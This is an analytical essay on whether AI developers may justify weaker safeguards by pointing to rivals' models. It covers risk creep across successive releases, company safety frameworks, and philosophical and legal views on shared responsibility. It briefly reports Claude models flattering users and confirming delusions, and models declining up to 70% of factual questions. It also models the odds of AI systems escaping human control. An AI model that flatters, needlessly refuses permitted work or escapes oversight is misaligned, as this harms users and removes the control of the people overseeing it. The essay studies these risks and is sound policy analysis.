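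The number of misusers may also grow. Murray and colleagues break cyber risk down into the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, their chance of success and the damage each success does. In their models, AI contributed to increases in all four, and no single factor dominated. A popular model without safeguards could lead people to try attacks they wouldn't otherwise have tried, or let the same people try more often.

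Nobody has good data on how many misusers would switch. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI on one type of attack, and the experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities of success. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. A company's estimate of how many people would switch would probably be no more reliable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, so many companies would not know whose behaviour to estimate.

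### Harms that grow with exposure

The availability of a similar model has little bearing on harms such as bad health advice. Unlike determined misusers, people who receive bad health advice weren't looking for it and wouldn't turn to another model to get it. A careless rival harms its own users, but that doesn't protect the people who use the company's model.

Suppose a company's chatbot handles 50 million health conversations a month. It gives 2 dangerous answers per million conversations with its safeguards on and 10 with them off. Dropping the safeguards raises the monthly total from 100 dangerous answers to 500. That increase of 400 is the same whether a rival's chatbot gives a thousand dangerous answers a month or none.

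A defender of the argument could reply that strict safeguards annoy people and drive them to worse products. If a fifth of the conversations moved to a rival that gives 10 dangerous answers per million, the company's chatbot would give 80 dangerous answers with the safeguards on and the rival's would give 100, for a total of 180. Dropping the safeguards and keeping those users would raise the total to 500. Dropping them would be harmless only if keeping them drove away every user.

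Williams and colleagues put mental health in the same category, including models that reinforce delusions or assist suicide attempts. The 2025 tests found a milder version of the problem in Claude models, whose developer has a reputation for caution. According to Briefly's summary, the models regularly flattered users and sometimes confirmed their delusions. Williams and colleagues think structural risks, which arise when AI changes the institutions and incentives around it, might also grow as more companies deploy risky models.

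### Loss of control

A model can escape human control without anyone misusing it, so this risk remains even if people who would misuse the model could use a similar one instead. If each model independently has a 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes rises from 1.99% with two models to 4.9% with five (1 − 0.99⁵). The fifth model adds 0.96 percentage points, almost as much as the 1 point added by the first.

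David Krueger compares this argument to laboratory safety in *marginal risk is bs*, an essay from the newsletter The Real AI. He imagines a laboratory so poorly secured that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Discovering that another laboratory is just as careless would not make the first one safer. Krueger also objects to the argument on moral grounds, but whether a company that adds no harm is free of blame is a separate question.

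Biosecurity is also one of the few fields where people reason from what others are already doing. Williams and colleagues note that if several laboratories already work with a virus, experts may consider the added risk from one more fairly low, although these laboratories operate under strict regulation. This reasoning makes more sense for theft than for accidents, because a thief who can already steal the virus from five laboratories gains little from a sixth, but the sixth could still have a leak.

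The argument that one more developer makes little difference works best when the existing risk is already very high. A commenter on Krueger's essay imagined developers who each have an 80% chance of building a superintelligence able to kill everyone. The first to succeed decides the outcome, and has a 90% chance of causing disaster. With two developers the chance of disaster is 86.4%, and with three it is 89.28%. The third adds only 2.88 percentage points because the other two would probably have caused the disaster anyway. Krueger accepted the correction but replied that simply adding the developers' risks together is more accurate when the risks are smaller. With independent risks of 1% each, a third developer adds 0.98 points to the 1.99% from the first two.

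The models may not fail independently, because AI companies use similar technology and may make the same mistakes. If all five models shared a single flaw and would escape in exactly the same circumstances, the chance of at least one escape would be 1%, and adding more models with that flaw would not raise it. If half of each model's risk came from a shared flaw and half from problems of its own, the chance for five models would be about 3%.

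This correlation helps the argument, but it also makes it more likely that several models fail at once. The chance that all five models escape is one in 10 billion if their risks are independent, but 1% if they fully share a flaw. If five escaped models would be harder to contain than one, correlation lowers the chance of any escape but could make the outcome much worse when one happens. A company that relies on correlation would need evidence that its model shares its rivals' flaws, and if it has that evidence, it ought to be fixing them.

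### Where the argument is strongest

The argument is much stronger when a company applies it to one narrow kind of misuse. Suppose fraudsters already write scam messages with a popular open-weight model that anyone can run cheaply. Suppose also that an independent tester gives that model and the company's model the same tasks, and finds that the company's model writes messages that are no more convincing, covers no more languages and costs no less to use. Almost every fraudster the company turned away would then go back to the open-weight model they already know, so a filter against scam messages on the company's model would prevent very little fraud.

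Even here, the conclusion applies only to that filter and does not justify weakening the company's protections against biological weapons, dangerous health advice or loss of control. It also no longer holds if the company's model improves or the rival's becomes harder to get.

The Frontier Model Forum accepts the same basic logic. It considers safety frameworks especially valuable for risks where a new model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools".

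Defenders of the argument add that safeguards have drawbacks. They take staff time and computing power, and they can block students, doctors and security researchers along with criminals. If a filter wrongly blocks 1 in 200 of 10 million legitimate questions a month, it blocks 50,000 of them. OpenAI saw a similar trade-off in the 2025 tests. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined as many as 70% of the questions, which avoided many false answers but made the models less useful.

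Defenders therefore want companies to put their effort where it prevents the most harm. If the safeguards in the invented example cost $3 million, they would prevent 1.5 successful attacks were the rival's model not available, at $2 million each. With the rival's model available, they prevent 0.45, at about $6.7 million each. Spending that much per attack would be wasteful against small frauds but very worthwhile against attacks that each kill 1,000 people.

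If people can already download the dangerous tool, other defences may do more good than another filter on a commercial model. A policy commentary on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes this point about biology, arguing that safeguards on frontier models alone are unlikely to deal with open-source tools already in circulation. A company could, for example, help pay for better screening of DNA orders, which would hinder an attacker whichever model they used.

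This is a good reason to move resources from one safeguard to a better one, but it doesn't justify a company keeping the savings. OpenAI's rule doesn't require the company to spend what it saves on other protections. Strict safeguards may also cost less than they seem to, since Williams and colleagues point out that a reputation for safety can attract customers, partners and staff.

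## How a chain of comparisons can raise total risk

A company that compares its own safeguards with a rival's model usually takes that model as given. But once the company releases its own model, other developers can use that release as their baseline. If each of them adds a little risk to what is already on the market, total risk can rise a lot even though every decision looks reasonable.

### How one release licenses the next

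Suppose a developer's policy permits any release that adds no more than a set amount of risk to what is already available. The developer finds the riskiest comparable model, shows that its own is only slightly riskier, and releases it. Its model is now the riskiest on the market. A second developer with the same policy uses that model as its baseline and adds its own permitted amount of risk, and a third developer then does the same with the second developer's model.

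The second release passes the test only because the first one happened, even if nobody intended this. The second developer's model is a follow-on release, which means that its developer justifies it wholly or partly by the availability of a comparable model. Risk creep is the build-up of absolute risk through steps like these, each of which looks small compared with the latest baseline.

A chain of comparisons can raise total risk only if some increase over the baseline is allowed and the baseline moves when someone releases a model. Total risk rises more slowly when developers use little of the allowed increase.

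### Six releases under three baselines

An invented example shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Companies A, B and C each have a model with a residual-risk score of 4, and the best open-weight model also scores 4. Each company allows a new release to score up to 1 point above the baseline, and every release uses the full point. The companies release six models in turn, and only the third, from C, has open weights. The table gives each new model's score under each baseline, assuming all three companies use the same one.

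| Release | Company | Baseline: riskiest existing model | Baseline: company's own predecessor | Baseline: best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | B | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 (open weights) | C | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | A | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | B | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | C | 10 | 6 | 6 |

Every report is accurate, and none shows an increase of more than 1 point. But the sixth model scores 10 if the companies measure from the riskiest existing model, and 6 if they use either of the other baselines.

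When the riskiest model is the baseline, every release raises the limit for everyone, so the top score after n releases is 4 + n. With a predecessor baseline, a company gains a point only from its own releases, and each company has made two. With an open-weight baseline, closed releases don't raise the limit, so the companies could have kept releasing closed models indefinitely without exceeding 5. The limit rose to 6 once C published the weights of a model that scored 5.

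That last change is permanent. All three companies could later withdraw their services or retrain their models, but the best model available for download would never again score below 5.

The riskiest-model baseline also hides large jumps by individual companies. C's models go from 4 to 7 to 10, but C reports each 3-point increase as 1 because A and B released models in between that had already raised the highest risk by 2.

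When companies measure from the riskiest existing model, the top score rises faster as the number of companies grows. If each company releases two models a year, three companies raise the top score by 6 points a year and six raise it by 12. With a predecessor baseline, it rises by 2 points a year regardless of the number of companies. But any limit per release gives a company a reason to release more often, since it can split a 3-point increase across three releases.

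The climb is faster only if at least two companies measure from the riskiest model. If only A did, while B and C used their own predecessors, all the scores would match the predecessor column. If B did too, its second release would reach 8.

Measurement errors can raise total risk further. Suppose each company overestimates the riskiest existing model by half a point. Each release then adds 1.5 points while its developer reports 1, and the sixth model scores 13. Williams and colleagues think safety standards are more likely to erode if companies misjudge marginal risk.

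Developers that use different baselines can also raise each other's limits. Suppose closed models may score up to 2 points more than the best open-weight model, and open-weight models may score up to 1 point less than the best closed one. The best closed model starts at 6 and the best open-weight model at 4. An open release reaches 5, which allows a closed release to reach 7, which allows an open one to reach 6. Every release follows the rules, yet both scores rise by a point each round. If closed models could score only 1 point above the open-weight baseline, the scores would stop rising at 5 for the open model and 6 for the closed one.

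How much total risk rises depends on how the harms combine. If all the risk comes from attackers who choose the most dangerous model, total risk rises from 4 to 10 under the riskiest-model baseline. If the harms add up, and each company withdraws its old model when it launches a new one, the three companies' combined score rises from 12 to 27 under that baseline, compared with 18 under a predecessor baseline.

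### Slow accumulation and sudden collapse

Risk accumulates slowly over the six releases, a pattern Williams and colleagues compare to a frog that doesn't notice its water heating up. Each company may be right that its own contribution is small, and each change may be smaller than the tests' margin of error. Someone who compared only consecutive releases might therefore never see a reason to object.

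Standards can also collapse suddenly. Suppose three companies each receive 1,000 dangerous requests a month and stop 95% of them, so 150 get through in total. One company drops its safeguards to save money, and the total rises to 1,100. The other two conclude that their own safeguards no longer achieve much and drop them too. All 3,000 requests then get through, and the two followers are responsible for 1,900 of the 2,850 extra ones. This assumes that people whose requests fail don't try another company. If they all did, all 3,000 would have got through as soon as the first company dropped its safeguards, and the followers would have added nothing.

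The developer that starts a collapse doesn't need a marginal-risk argument. It may not care about the risk, or it may have other reasons for using weaker safeguards. Williams and colleagues note that Meta considers benefits as well as risks when deciding how to release models below its critical threshold, which could lead it to choose weaker safeguards. Other companies could then cite Meta's model as their baseline without having weighed the same benefits.

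A collapse is easier to notice than slow accumulation, and Williams and colleagues expect a faster public backlash against it. They consider both outcomes plausible unless a government or another body intervenes, and in the slow case someone has to monitor total risk across the industry.

The two can also combine. If C had ignored its own limit and the third release in the example had scored 9 instead of 7, the next three could have scored 10, 11 and 12 even with every developer following the rules again.

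### Would OpenAI's promise stop either one?

In April 2025 OpenAI promised that if it ever relaxed its safeguards because of another developer, it would keep them more protective than that developer's. It said this was to avoid a race to the bottom.

If the careless developer suddenly abandons its safety standards, the promise stops OpenAI from lowering its own standards as far, but still allows it to lower them a lot. Only OpenAI's separate condition, that overall risk must not meaningfully increase, could prevent that.

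The promise would do more if every developer made it. Companies could then weaken their safeguards to match a rival's, but they could not cite a rival to justify going below the weakest already in use. A collapse could still begin with a developer that had not made the promise or that broke it.

OpenAI's rule could also allow its safeguards to weaken gradually. Suppose they stop 95% of dangerous requests. A rival's safeguards stop 85%, then 75%, then 65%, and each time OpenAI relaxes its own until they are 2 points ahead. OpenAI would end at 67%, with 33% of dangerous requests getting through instead of 5%. It would have to judge each time that overall risk had not meaningfully increased, but the rule sets no limit on the sum of several small increases.

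The promise concerns safeguards, but the risk also depends on the model's capabilities. Suppose a rival's model would contribute to 10 attacks a year without safeguards, and its safeguards prevent 60% of them, leaving 4. OpenAI's model would contribute to 20 without safeguards, and its safeguards prevent 70%, leaving 6. OpenAI's model would then be more dangerous despite its stronger safeguards. The rise in risk across all six releases in the example could come from growing capabilities, without any company weakening a safeguard.

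The promise may change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework that contains the promise, after its Astra model came close to the critical threshold for hacking.

### What company policies allow

Alaga and Chen's *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025) reviews the safety policies of AI developers and divides their baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen found that developers did not consistently specify which type they used.

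The inconsistency matters because the risk figure for the same model can vary widely depending on the baseline. In the example, the sixth model is at worst 6 points riskier than the models the companies started with and 1 point riskier than the fifth. A reader who sees only "an increase of 1 point" can't tell how much risk has built up. A company that switched from a pre-AI to a post-AI baseline between two reports could make its marginal risk appear to fall while absolute risk rose.

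Alaga and Chen worry that a shift towards post-AI baselines could make every model look safe enough on its own while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. They recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. The first two steps would make risk creep easier to detect. The third would reduce the risk, but no developer could do it alone if most of the risk came from other companies' models.

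In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum similarly warned that models could together raise risk significantly even if each stays below the threshold for a new risk. It added that irresponsible developers might release dangerous models, which would shift the baseline for everyone. An industry body has little reason to exaggerate a fault in its members' policies, so the warning deserves some weight.

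Small changes in wording can affect how easily a chain continues. Google's February 2025 framework, as the Forum quotes it, allowed lower security for a model similar to widely available ones that had not "demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". By September, Google was instead comparing its models with public ones that had weaker security. Under the February wording, Google could not have used a model as a comparison once it was proven to have contributed to severe risks, but the September wording has no such condition.

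Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Several companies measured risk relative to competitors, which Stelling and colleagues thought could weaken standards across the industry over time. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many thresholds used subjective terms such as "severe" or "acceptable".

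The invented example is optimistic in this respect, because its companies keep to a fixed limit of 1 point. A company with no stated limit can tolerate a larger increase each time, and outsiders will struggle to notice. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification. However, they scored what companies had written, which may differ from what the companies do.

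These warnings are not independent. Williams and colleagues cite the Forum as well as Alaga and Chen. Ziosi and colleagues, who warn that shifting baselines may let absolute risk rise undetected, also cite Alaga and Chen. All of them analyse what about a dozen policies would permit, so their agreement is not evidence that risk creep is happening.

### Anthropic's 2023 reference world

One current threshold uses a baseline that rivals can't move. It appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and covers new kinds of chemical and biological weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model crosses the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to design and deploy such a weapon without recruiting a world-leading specialist, as the team would "otherwise" have had to do. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates,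 and assumes there are perhaps a few hundred such specialists. A footnote to "otherwise" gives the example of a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023.

Suppose a rival releases a model in 2027 that can do the specialist's job, and Anthropic then develops one that can do it equally well. Anthropic's model changes nothing compared with the 2027 market, because the team could already use the rival's. But it crosses the threshold when the baseline is 2023, because it replaces a specialist the team would have needed then.

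The policy also measures the pace of AI research against a fixed rate. One way for a model to cross the threshold for automated research is for progress to reach double the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic saw before AI contributed significantly to the work. If progress became 30% faster every year, it would reach about 2.2 times the original rate in three years (1.3³ ≈ 2.2), but a comparison with the previous year would never show a doubling.

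These references determine whether a model counts as dangerous, but they don't limit how much risk Anthropic may accept once it does. When a model crosses the weapons threshold, the company plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses, and to send policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to such threats. The threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, which covers help for people with basic technical training, has no reference year.

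### Documented cases in 2025 and 2026

Models become more capable every year, so risk could rise even if developers ignored one another. A rise in risk therefore doesn't show that one release was used to justify another. Better evidence would be a case where a developer released a riskier model, or used weaker safeguards, because an earlier release had made this acceptable. Documenting a chain would also require a second developer that relied on the first one's release in the same way.

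The clearest documented link is gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in August 2025 partly because it added little to what existing open-weight models from Chinese developers could do in biology. OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with its own o3, which was below its High threshold, so it was not relying only on what others had released. The release would become part of a chain if a later developer cited gpt-oss to defend a more dangerous model.

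The assessment of Claude Opus 4.8 relied on an earlier model in a weaker sense. Because Opus 4.8 did not surpass Anthropic's most capable existing model, it received less scrutiny than a more capable model would have, but it did not raise the company's capability baseline. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report uses earlier models as evidence of how new ones are likely to behave, which is different from treating their risk as a level that a new model is allowed to match.

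Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy, which Williams and Freund reviewed, shows that expectations about rivals can loosen a company's commitments. But Anthropic was changing a policy rather than releasing a model, and was preparing for what rivals might do, not responding to a particular model.

Here & Now's July radio report, *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), covers an outside review that found leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. This retreat is consistent with erosion, but cost, commercial pressure or a change of mind could explain it just as well as a rival's release.

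A commenter on *marginal risk is bs* thought that nobody justifies building advanced AI by its small marginal risk, and that developers instead believe they are improving the odds of a good future. Krueger replied that he was criticizing the adoption of marginal risk as an official concept, not any particular person's reasons. The gpt-oss release shows that a developer has used the argument for an individual model, even if it isn't why the company exists.

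Two events in late 2026 count against a general collapse. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model the company had rated Critical for cybersecurity and that it required stronger safeguards. Constantin had reported that OpenAI's new monitoring would add about 20% to computing costs. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November so that its safety and security measures could keep pace. Companies in a race to the bottom would avoid such burdens. But risk can still accumulate slowly while safeguards improve, if capabilities grow faster.

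There is therefore strong evidence that policies permit follow-on releases, and gpt-oss is good evidence that at least one developer has relied partly on this reasoning. The evidence that a chain has raised total risk is weak, since none of these cases includes a second link. Part of a chain could also be hidden from the public, because a company can consider rivals' models in an internal decision without saying so.

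### When a step adds nothing

A defender of market baselines can reply that the top score rises in the six-release example only because each company may add a point. The defender is right that if each release only matches what is already available, the top score won't rise, however many releases there are.

The reply holds best for narrow kinds of misuse, such as scam messages that fraudsters already write with a cheap open-weight model. Releasing another model that is no more useful to them leaves the amount of fraud unchanged, and later developers have no higher baseline to cite.

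Few policies forbid any increase in risk. OpenAI permits a change that does not "meaningfully" increase overall risk, and Anthropic, in its former exception, assumed that its own contribution would be "small". Both words allow some increase, and tests often can't distinguish a small increase from none. If a test misses differences of less than half a point, 20 releases could each appear to add nothing and together add almost 10 points.

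The Frontier Model Forum mentions an approach that comes closer to allowing no added risk. Developers would commit to safety standards at least as strict as the current ecosystem baseline and share enough information about their safeguards to make this possible. This would prevent risk from slowly accumulating if the baseline were the usual standard among careful developers and never fell. If the baseline were the weakest standard in use, a single careless release could still lower it for everyone.

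A company can also add risk by matching the riskiest model already released. Suppose two companies have models that score 4 and a third releases one that scores 10. If the first two then raise their models to 10, the top score stays the same, but the combined score rises from 18 to 30. The combined score matters for harms that grow with use, such as bad medical advice.

A step that adds no risk today can also prevent risk from falling later. Suppose company A's model has a risk score of 6 and a rival's has 9, and A lets its own rise to 9 because misusers can already use the rival's. The rival then repairs its safeguards, and its model's score falls to 6. If A had stayed at 6, the highest score on the market would now be 6. Instead it is still 9, and the rival can cite A's model as a reason to undo its repairs. This problem doesn't arise with an open-weight baseline, which can't fall.

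An increase can also be small because the existing risk is already extremely high, so a limit on marginal risk can be easier to meet when the world is more dangerous. For example, a model with an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe would fail a limit of 1 percentage point if there were no other dangerous models. It would pass if existing models already had a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe, because it would raise the total only to 91%.

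## Responsibility when others are already taking the same risk

A developer that raises the risk of catastrophe from 90% to 91% adds only one percentage point. Even if that figure is right, and such estimates are often too low, the developer still has to justify taking part in something it may agree nobody should be doing. Philosophers and judges have examined the old excuse that "others would do it anyway" in cases unrelated to AI.

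### The view that only the difference counts

Consequentialists judge an act by its results, so they compare what happens if someone does it with what happens if that person doesn't. Harm that would occur either way doesn't affect the comparison. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) defends this way of measuring harms and benefits with the example of a rescue. You can save one person's life or another person's arm. Somebody else will certainly save the life if you don't, but nobody else can save the arm. On this view, you should save the arm, because that leaves people better off overall.

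*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) argues that if everyone else is determined to cause a harm and certain to succeed whatever you do, holding back is pointless and the fault lies with them. This is the strongest form of a view that supports the competitor and open-weight baselines, since both describe what would be available without the new release. If an attacker will certainly get the same help elsewhere, refusing does nothing for the victims. The view also underlies the argument that a careful developer achieves little by pausing alone.

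That defence works only if the others would go ahead no matter what. The same essay treats it as a more serious problem for a moral theory if people who all follow it correctly can together cause harm. Suppose three developers each judge their choice only by the difference it makes, and each would stop if the other two did. Each sees the others going ahead, concludes that stopping alone would achieve nothing, and goes ahead too. None of them is a determined wrongdoer, so none can use the defence that the others are.

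### "If I don't, someone else will"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover's 1975 essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* examines the excuse that someone else would do the same thing anyway. One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if the country did no such research but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job otherwise. Glover points out that there is always someone willing to be a hired killer or a police torturer, so the excuse would justify almost anything.

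Even so, as Pomona College's course notes *Making No Difference* (2021) explain, Glover accepts that an act that makes no difference isn't wrong. But he thinks people are too quick to assume that their own acts make none. One reason is that they confuse two kinds of threshold. In an election, a single vote either changes the result or does nothing. In a power shortage, leaving a heater on might lengthen the blackout by a hundredth of a second. Nobody notices that, but each extra heater makes the blackout longer.

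Glover illustrates the second kind with a village where 100 armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch. A week later they return, now wanting to avoid doing harm. Each plate holds 100 beans, so each bandit takes one bean from every plate, because no villager can notice the loss of one bean. Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) quotes the original, in which the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm". The villagers are as hungry as before, and each bandit has again eaten 100 beans. Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, a contribution too small to notice counts as a fraction of the noticeable harm rather than as zero. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

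The principle applies to AI harms that build up gradually. If 100 developers' models each add a little false text to the internet, and together make search results unreliable, each developer is responsible for about 1% of the damage and can't excuse its share by pointing to the other 99. The principle is less useful for a single catastrophic attack that any one of several models could make possible. That case is more like an election, where Glover thinks a vote that doesn't change the result has no direct effect on it.

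In the case of the weapons scientist, Glover relies mainly on side effects. Someone who turns the job down may do more useful research. A principled refusal may also make colleagues think less of weapons work, and it lets the scientist campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. Some side effects reinforce themselves, as when people sell a currency because others are selling. A developer that lowers its safeguards because its rivals have done so can similarly encourage another to do the same. When several developers cite one another to justify lower safeguards, each should count its influence on the others as part of the difference it makes.

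Side effects don't always favour refusing, however. Glover imagines a scientist with little influence, a large family to support and almost no chance of other work, and concedes that the balance could then favour taking the job. He is also sceptical of a principle he takes from Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, that evil may come into the world but not through me. Glover thinks people who follow it may avoid doing wrong themselves but leave others worse off. A developer that stays in the race because it believes it is more careful than its rivals could use the same argument against withdrawing, but only if it is right about the good it does.

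### Harms that no single developer could prevent

Parfit describes two gunmen who shoot someone at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed the victim, so neither gunman made a difference given what the other did. Anyone who considers only the effects of each separate act must conclude that neither acted wrongly, which Parfit calls absurd. He still measures the harm of an act by the difference it makes, but adds that people can act wrongly by taking part in a harm they cause together, even if no single act makes a difference.

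Two developers are in a similar position if they release equally dangerous models in the same week and a terrorist needs only one. Each can truthfully say that the attack would have been possible without its model. Under Parfit's principle, both act wrongly, because the terrorist would not have had this help if neither had released its model.

Parfit's principle limits responsibility to the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. In one of his examples, X tricks a victim into drinking poison, and Y kills the victim before the poison works. If Y would have killed the victim even without the poison, X and Y are both responsible. In another version, Y kills the victim only because they are already dying and killing them will save someone else's life. X alone could then have prevented the death, and Parfit thinks Y does the right thing.

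Applied to AI, this is more lenient toward some follow-on releases than it first appears. If a second developer releases a model only because an equally dangerous one is permanently available, and the release adds no harm and does some good, that developer resembles Y in the second version, and the first developer is responsible for the danger. But if each developer would have released its model regardless of what the other did, they can't both claim to be following the other.

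Parfit also considers two people who each choose between two options. The outcome is best if both choose option 2, second-best if both choose option 1, and bad if they choose differently. When both choose option 1, each has made the best choice given what the other did, but they could have done better together. Parfit thinks that someone who could have persuaded the group to switch ought to have done so. By this standard, a developer that justifies a risk by its rivals' conduct must also show that it tried to change that conduct. Anthropic's policy similarly requires an account of the company's efforts to encourage regulation.

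Nefsky objects in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* that Parfit hasn't explained why someone whose act makes no difference belongs to the harmful group. The philosopher Christopher Kutz has suggested that people belong to a group when they intend to do their part in a shared project. But rival developers don't usually share a project, and the danger they create together is more like pollution from many drivers.

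Developers could start a shared project to prevent the harm, for example by agreeing on common safeguards. Nefsky argues that this doesn't explain why anyone should join if joining would change nothing. In her view, appeals to participation or fairness work only if a person's act could play a significant part in bringing about the outcome. A model that an attacker uses arguably plays such a part, even if another model would have served as well, but it is harder to blame a developer whose model no attacker uses.

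### Small chances of a large effect

Even someone who counts only the difference an action makes has to take small risks seriously when the stakes are high. Parfit imagines nuclear engineers who ignore one-in-a-million risks. Suppose there are 10 reactors, each with 1,000 components, and each component has a one-in-a-million chance per day of causing a catastrophe. The engineers run that risk a million times in 100 days, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%. Similarly, a release that raises the chance of an event killing a million people by a tenth of a percentage point adds 1,000 expected deaths.

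Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, uses the same kind of reasoning to defend consequentialism. A butcher ignores individual sales but orders another crate of 25 chickens each time 25 have sold. If the day's total is an exact multiple of 25, any customer could have prevented the last order by not buying. A shopper who doesn't know the total has a 1 in 25 chance of being in that position, in which case their purchase causes 25 more chickens to suffer. The expected harm is 1/25 × 25, or one chicken, the same as if the butcher replaced every chicken individually.

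Developers may face similar tipping points. Suppose ten companies all use a costly safeguard, and the practice will collapse once some unknown number of them drop it. If a collapse would cause 500 deaths, and a company has a 1 in 10 chance of triggering it by dropping the safeguard, then dropping it causes 50 deaths in expectation. Each company would therefore be wrong to call its own contribution negligible by pointing to the other nine.

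Kagan's argument depends on the shopper's uncertainty. If the shopper knew that exactly 66 other people would buy a chicken that day, a 67th purchase would not lead to another order. Kagan says a consequentialist would then have no objection to the purchase, leaving aside its influence on other people. A developer that knew its release could not make anything worse would be in the same position, but one with only a rough estimate of its rivals' plans would not.

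Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, rejects this appeal to expected consequences. The sum in the chicken example comes to one only because the chance of making a difference and the size of that difference balance exactly. If the butcher kept a large surplus and ignored small changes in sales, the expected effect of a purchase could be much smaller. Likewise, a developer can't assume that being one of ten companies gives it a 1 in 10 chance of making the difference. The chance could be higher or lower, and the developer needs evidence for whichever estimate it uses.

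Some harms don't seem to have a tipping point. Parfit imagines a thousand torturers who each raise their victims' pain by too little to notice but together cause severe pain. Kagan argues that at least one step must change how a victim feels. The victim reports no pain at the start and severe pain at the end, so the report must change at some step.

Nefsky challenged this in a 2011 reply to Kagan, arguing in part that some other factor might have caused the change if a particular torturer had not acted. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) answers that an earlier increase must then have been responsible. In *Making a vague difference* (2024), Gunnemyr thinks Nefsky exposed serious shortcomings in Kagan's argument without showing that his conclusion was wrong. Gunnemyr argues that every such case has a threshold, but that crossing it need not cause a perceptible change.

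The disagreement matters for gradual harms such as the spread of false text. If there is always a point at which one more contribution makes things worse, each developer has some chance of reaching it and should count that chance. If there isn't, 100 developers could do serious damage together while each truthfully said that its own model made no difference. Nobody would then be responsible if we counted only the difference each developer made, so we would need a principle that assigns responsibility by share or to the group.

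### The dispute over marginal risk in AI

David Krueger's essay *marginal risk is bs* applies the same doubts to AI companies. He compares them to a careless laboratory doing gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new properties and can make them more dangerous. He thinks the laboratory can't excuse itself by pointing to another that is just as careless.

Most people would agree, but the example doesn't refute the view that only added risk counts. Each laboratory can have its own leak, so the second adds almost as much risk as the first. Someone who holds that view would still want both to improve their security. A harder test would be a world where a pandemic was already almost certain, so that a second careless laboratory added very little risk.

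Krueger accepts that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes a reasonable excuse, but doubts that many people would accept it for putting everyone's lives at risk. He also calls the reasoning anti-cooperative, because developers should be coordinating so that nobody builds a system with unacceptable risks. He adds that there are only three to ten frontier developers, so one developer's marginal risk should be just three to ten times smaller than the total. If the total risk of extinction were 10%, each company's marginal risk would still be 1 to 3 percentage points.

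The commenter's example of three developers racing to build a superintelligence shows why that estimate can be too high. The total risk is 89.28%, but each developer adds only 2.88 points given the other two, so their marginal risks add up to 8.64 points. If all three published accurate marginal-risk reports, a reader who added them up would miss more than 80 points, or about nine-tenths of the total risk.

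Splitting the total equally would give each developer 29.76 points and leave nothing out. But Parfit and Kagan both reject equal shares as a guide to what one person should do. In one of Parfit's examples, four people are enough to save 100 trapped miners, and you could instead save ten other people by yourself. If you join the four, equal shares would credit you with 20 lives, but the ten people die needlessly. A developer deciding what to do while its rivals' plans are fixed should therefore look at the difference it makes, while a regulator deciding what all the developers may do together needs the total.

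Krueger also told the commenter that a developer facing such a large risk would probably have its own reasons not to go first. The developers would then have a coordination problem like Parfit's matching game, and assurances from one another might be enough to stop them. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, expects some companies to race even if everyone else stops. If he is right, a careful developer has a better excuse for going ahead, but this doesn't excuse the companies that would race regardless.

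### What a court might ask

A court deciding whether a company should pay for a harm usually considers separately whether the company failed to take reasonable care and whether that failure caused the harm. A company that argues that everyone does the same thing is disputing the first point, while one that argues that the harm would have happened anyway is disputing the second.

Courts normally start with the but-for test for causation, under which a defendant caused a harm only if it would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. A driver who runs a red light and hits a pedestrian meets the test if the pedestrian would otherwise have crossed safely. Neither of Parfit's two gunmen meets it, because the other's bullet would have killed the victim anyway.

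Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends a career at five asbestos mines, none of which provides protection. Exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. If one mine had protected the worker, the exposure at the other four would still have caused the disease, so no mine meets the but-for test. Courts in some jurisdictions would nevertheless hold each company liable. Otherwise every company could use the others' carelessness to excuse its own, and the worker would get nothing.

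The mines also show a problem with Parfit's definition of a group. Preventing the disease would have required at least four of the five mines to protect the worker, but any four would have been enough, so there is no single smallest group. Parfit noticed the same problem in a rescue where five people do a job that needs four. According to Nefsky, Parfit later admitted that his principles left out the acts he was trying to include. A court that holds all five mines liable doesn't have to choose among the groups of four.

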